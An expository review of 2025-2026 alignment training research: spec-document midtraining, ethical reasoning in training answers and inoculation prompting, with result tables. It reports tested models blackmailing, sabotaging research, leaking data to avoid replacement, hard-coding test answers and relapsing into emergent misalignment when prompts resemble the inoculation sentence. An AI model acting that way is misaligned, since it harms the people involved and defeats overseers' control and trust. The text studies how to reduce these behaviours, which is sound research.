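Suppose the examples are conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese. The conversations fit all three explanations, just as the labels in Ma and Ying's two corners fit more than one rule.

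Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents to choose between the explanations. A model spec is a text in which a developer describes how a model should behave. They wrote two specs that justified the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and one by pro-American values. The experiment then had three steps:

1. Generate a varied collection of documents that discuss one of the specs, and train a Llama 3.1-8B model on them. Do the same with a second copy of the model and the other spec.
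2. Fine-tune both models on the same conversations about cheese.
3. Test both on subjects other than cheese.

Step 1 is called midtraining because it comes between general pretraining and fine-tuning. In the tests, the model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

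Li and colleagues invented both reasons, and each worked with the same labels. The method therefore teaches the model whatever reason the documents give, whether or not anyone used that reason to choose the labels. In the terms used for human teachers, the documents state what ought to count, and a mistaken statement would probably influence the model too.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. They wanted to separate two effects, because reading about American values could make a model more pro-American without changing what it learns from the cheese conversations. Let T be the strength of the value, D mean that the model trained on the documents, and F mean that it was fine-tuned on the cheese conversations. The documents change what the model learns from the conversations if

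$$T(D, F) - T(\text{no } D, F) - T(D, \text{no } F) + T(\text{no } D, \text{no } F) > 0.$$

For example, suppose the documents raise the score by 0.10 without the conversations (from 0.50 to 0.60) and by 0.18 with them (from 0.52 to 0.70). Only the extra 0.08 is evidence that the documents changed how the model generalised from the cheese conversations.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
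|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve effects were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the materials and used one training run per condition, where the original used four. The effect seems real but unreliable at this scale, and a value that one model picks up easily may have no effect on another.

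### Fewer harmful actions

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a safety problem. The model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

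The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools or emails, so the test was very different from the training. The baseline in the table was fine-tuned on such conversations with written reasoning before each answer, so the comparison is between rationales for single answers and documents that explain the whole task.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning with reasoning |
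|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

In their own tests of the released models, Baines and colleagues got 47.9% and 3.3% for the last two columns on Qwen2.5, and 14.0% and 10.7% on Qwen3. These results reproduced the large gain on Qwen2.5 but showed only a small one on Qwen3. On both models, training on documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning also did better than fine-tuning with reasoning but no documents.

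The advantage of the documents depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied it from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and kept the documents at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to get the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. The theory of explanation constraints predicts that the advantage will shrink in this kind of way as examples are added. However, the test can't show much difference when both rates are near zero, so a harder test might still show one.

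### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Li and colleagues tested whether giving a model the reasons for its rules matters. They compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules. The second also explained the values behind them. The third split the rules into many subrules instead of explaining them, and was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

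Both longer specs reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. They also reduced a particular fault in the models' reasoning, where a model reinterprets a safety rule so that it justifies harm:

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations were better at preventing this misuse, perhaps because a rule is harder to twist when its purpose is stated. But subrules also helped, so some of the benefit of a longer spec comes from describing the intended behaviour in more detail. A teacher who cannot explain a rule may still help by listing more of the cases it covers.

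### When a few examples contradict the reason

In the cheese experiment, every example was consistent with the stated reason. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when some examples are not. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can either follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had fewer voyages, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, using 190 million tokens for each. Both were versions of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters.

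Fine-tuning used 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. A second version replaced 164 of these (2%) with examples that fitted only the other motive. The table shows how often each model followed the motive in its documents when the two motives conflicted.

| Motive in the documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% fit only the other motive |
|---|---|---|
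| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

This is not unreasonable for the student. When 2% of the examples favour the cheapest crew against the charter, the lowest price fits all of the labels and the charter fits only 98%, so the two rules no longer fit equally well. This is a problem when those examples are mistakes, which a teacher might have hoped to correct by explaining the rule. In ordinary conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

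The safety experiment was less fragile. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples were reversed, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When 20% were reversed, the rate with the documents returned to 67%, its level before any of this training.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a description is enough to teach a model rules that its fine-tuning examples never show. The charter had seven clauses, and the examples used five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% without them. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. These documents included worked cases of dispatchers applying the two clauses. Replacing the cases with general descriptions of the same length shrank the gain in both models, so some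 of the apparent learning from explanation was learning from examples in the documents.

The type of later training also matters. In another Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful answers instead of giving it answers to copy. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported in March 2026 that the effects of its documents mostly faded after training on mathematics and coding. Those documents were stories and articles about AI systems choosing well or badly, which are a looser kind of information than explanations of a spec.

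### Reasons inside the answers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put reasons into the training answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from the same kind of misbehaviour. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios that tempted it to do so. The average rate was 22%.

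They first tried to fix this by training the model on about 10,000 responses to similar scenarios, keeping only those in which it resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate to 15%, a small improvement given how closely the training scenarios resembled the test.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within established rules. They removed the instruction before training. The model still resisted the temptation in every response, but it more often discussed its ethical reasons instead of simply ignoring the harmful option. After training on the best set of these responses, the rate was about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 responses, so the difference did not come from the amount of data.

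They also built a dataset that looked much less like the test. In these conversations a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, while in the test the model itself faces the dilemma and can act. The pipeline had six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave, into short sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
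3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the message.
5. Generate a response under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the response to fit it better.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Responses that resist temptation | 30 million | 15% |
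| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without step 4 | – | 2% |
| Advice, without step 6 | – | 19% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of behaviour. This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to pass one kind of scenario.

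### Is it the reasons or the quality?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but the last row of the table makes that conclusion harder to judge. Without the final rewrite, the advice data still consisted of ethical dilemmas and thoughtful answers written under an instruction to follow the constitution, yet training on it lowered the rate only from 22% to 19%. So advice on ethical questions is not enough, and something in the rewritten responses produced nearly all of the reduction.

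Claude's rewrite may have given better reasons, but it may also have corrected bad advice, covered more considerations or changed the tone. A cleaner test would keep the advice fixed and remove only the explanation, or improve the responses in other ways without adding reasons. Shuffled explanations would also be a useful control, as they were in earlier experiments on text.

The first pair of datasets comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning, because the model resists temptation in both. But the extra instruction can change the model's behaviour as well as its reasoning. In one quoted response, the model refuses to falsify performance data, then proposes to document the unfair standard and raise it through the proper channels. A model trained on this response learns an alternative to both sabotage and silence. The evidence supports training on carefully reasoned answers, but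 it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the reasons themselves.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents, as Li and colleagues had done. With documents about the constitution and a large share of stories about well-behaved AI systems, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material described the blackmail test. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. However, Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only mathematics, coding and similar tasks. Later training may preserve the effect of the documents when it encourages the same behaviour.

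*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes a similar combination for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was trained first on documents about its traits and then on conversations that demonstrate them. The conversations were effective at making the traits carry over to new situations.

### Naming the shortcut

The teacher can also name the rule that the model should not learn. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add to each training prompt a sentence that describes or requests the unwanted behaviour. They leave the answers unchanged and remove the sentence at test time.

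One experiment by Wichers and colleagues directly tests shortcut shift. Llama 3 8B Instruct had to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained the review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this relationship in the test reviews.

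Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to use the shortcut, which lowered its accuracy on the test reviews. In the inoculated version, every training prompt included a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Training with the best of six such sentences recovered most of the lost accuracy. Even the worst of the six did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a test-time warning that reviews in any category could have any score. These results are averages over at least ten training runs.

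As a control, Wichers and colleagues used sentences that named the wrong concept, saying that reviews about food or shoe size had higher sentiment. These worked much worse. A model might behave differently simply because its test prompt lacks a sentence that was always there in training. But the shoe-size sentence was also missing from the test prompt, so most of the benefit must have come from naming the right concept.

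In a second version, the shortcut was food and the prompts did not list topics, so the model had to detect the shortcut in the review itself. Inoculation again did better than every baseline.

The sentence about ambiance is information about how the training set was put together. Each label is still a real rating, but the selection of reviews created a link that does not hold elsewhere. In another experiment the labels themselves were flawed, because the model trained on programs that hard-coded the expected answer to one test instead of solving the problem generally. The added sentence was a request for code that works only on the given test, which accurately describes those programs. Training with the sentence led the model to write more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than training without it. With two of the four sentences tested, the model wrote more correct programs than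 it had before training, even though every training example was hard-coded.

Inoculation prompting resembles marking a feature as irrelevant, since the teacher identifies the shortcut and leaves the model to find another rule. Nobody has to locate the feature in each input or design a penalty, but the model has to understand the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this requirement in a companion paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented associations could inoculate the model only after it had learned them.

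### Why asking for bad behaviour can prevent it

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of the effect. Let T(M, C) be how strongly a model M shows a trait in context C. M₀ is the model before training, and M_s is the model after training with the sentence s in its prompts. C₀ is the plain prompt, C_s is the prompt with the sentence, and T* is how strongly the training answers show the trait. Then

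$$T(M_s, C_0) = T(M_0, C_0) + k\,\big(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\big).$$

Training has to close the gap between how the model already behaves when the sentence is in the prompt and the behaviour in the training answers. The factor k is the share of this change that carries over to the prompt without the sentence. In a test with 32 combinations of traits and prompts, k was consistently close to 1.

Suppose the trait is rating ambiance reviews too highly, on a scale from 0 to 100. The untrained model scores 10, the training data score 80, and k is 0.9.

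| Sentence in the training prompts | Score with the sentence, before training | Score without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Names shoe size | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 70 = 73 |
| Names ambiance | 70 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 |
| Exaggerates the effect of ambiance | 90 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |

A sentence that produces the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training should therefore work better. The correlation between the two was 0.90 in the review experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other comparisons.

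On this account, the sentence does not have to be true. The last row of the example overstates the shortcut and gives the best result. An appendix to *Teaching Claude Why* describes a related case, in which an instruction telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals preceded highly ethical training answers. Kutasov and colleagues report that this instruction reduced misalignment further, even though it completely misdescribed the answers. The formula predicts this because the instruction widens the gap that training has to close, this time in the desired direction.

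Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the sentence with a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached the adapter, kept it fixed while the model trained on the flawed data, and then discarded it. On average across nine tests, this suppressed unwanted traits at least as well as prompts did, though the uncertainty was large. An adapter with random weights did not suppress them, and one trained on an unrelated trait had a weaker effect. The teacher's knowledge therefore does not have to reach the model in words, but someone still has to know which trait is unwanted to train the right adapter.

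The formula does not explain the result of the programming experiment. None of the sentences made the Qwen 2 model write fake solutions before fine-tuning, so according to the formula they should not have helped, but they did. Wichers and colleagues note that this model had not been trained to follow instructions. It may have learned to connect the sentence with the behaviour during fine-tuning.

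### Wording and side effects

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In one experiment, a model learned to agree with users who proposed solutions to arithmetic problems, because the users in the training data were always right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" prevented much of this habit, but was far less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond". For the restaurant reviews, describing the link between ambiance and sentiment worked better than telling the model to give such reviews higher scores.

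The sentence also has to target the right problem. Mallen, one of the co-authors, points out that the best sentences for fine-tuning were quite specific, so developers need to know how the model will misbehave before they can write them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, even though the inoculation was meant to stop them from agreeing with it.

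A larger concern is that the model may still show the unwanted behaviour when given certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many other situations. Inoculation prevented this on standard tests, but the behaviour returned when the test prompt resembled the training sentence, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. For example, Riché and colleagues found that in models inoculated with a sentence about an evil assistant, a prompt saying the assistant was *not* evil could trigger the behaviour.

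*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activations for it are closer to those for the training sentence. Similarity between activations predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts. Dubiński and colleagues found that the behaviour came back less when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning, but it still came back in both cases. Fixed adapters left far fewer prompts that triggered the behaviour than training prompts did, probably because nothing resembling the adapters remains after training.

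Wanted behaviour can become tied to the prompt too. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that when training prompts contain a fixed sentence, even an arbitrary one, a trait learned in training may not appear without that sentence. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from the change of prompt rather than its meaning. Varying the wording during training restored the wanted traits but also brought back some of the unwanted ones. The change of prompt is a less likely explanation for the restaurant-review results, which had a wrong-concept control, than for results from experiments without one.

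Inoculated models may also be easier to misuse. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more likely to show the unwanted behaviour on request. One was the review model, which relied more heavily on ambiance when prompted to.

### The intended reason or the unwanted one

| | Documents about a spec | Reasons in the answers | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
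| What the words convey | Why the intended behaviour is right | Why this response is right | Which unwanted rule or behaviour the data show |
| Where they appear | In training before the examples | In each example's answer | In each example's prompt |
| What the teacher must know | The intended reason | The intended reason, applied to each case | The unwanted behaviour, in advance |
| Main weakness found so far | A few contrary examples can override them | Hard to separate from better answers in general | Similar prompts can bring the behaviour back |

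Stating the intended reason selects one explanation from all those that fit the examples, whereas naming an unwanted reason rules out only that one. If the cheese documents had included only the explanation that price was irrelevant, the model could still have learned pro-American values or a plain liking for cream cheese. Inoculation worked for the restaurant reviews because the language model had already learned a good deal about sentiment, so the better rule was readily available once the shortcut was accounted for. In an unfamiliar task, the model might not have a better rule so readily available.

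The two kinds of information also differ in how well they work with flawed examples. Examples that contradict a stated reason can override it, and in the experiment with trading crews, 164 were enough to do so. An inoculation prompt is designed for flawed examples and can work even when all of them are flawed. When the examples were clean, it did not significantly harm performance on the main tasks that Wichers and colleagues tried.

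Using both would be a natural next step. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried something close to this on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had been pretrained in a way meant to make them better behaved. After training on harmful data, all three gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time, so the special pretraining had provided little protection. Strong inoculation prompts reduced the rate to 0.2% to 0.3% in all three. However, the pretraining was general and, unlike the cheese documents, gave no reasons for the particular examples the models later saw.
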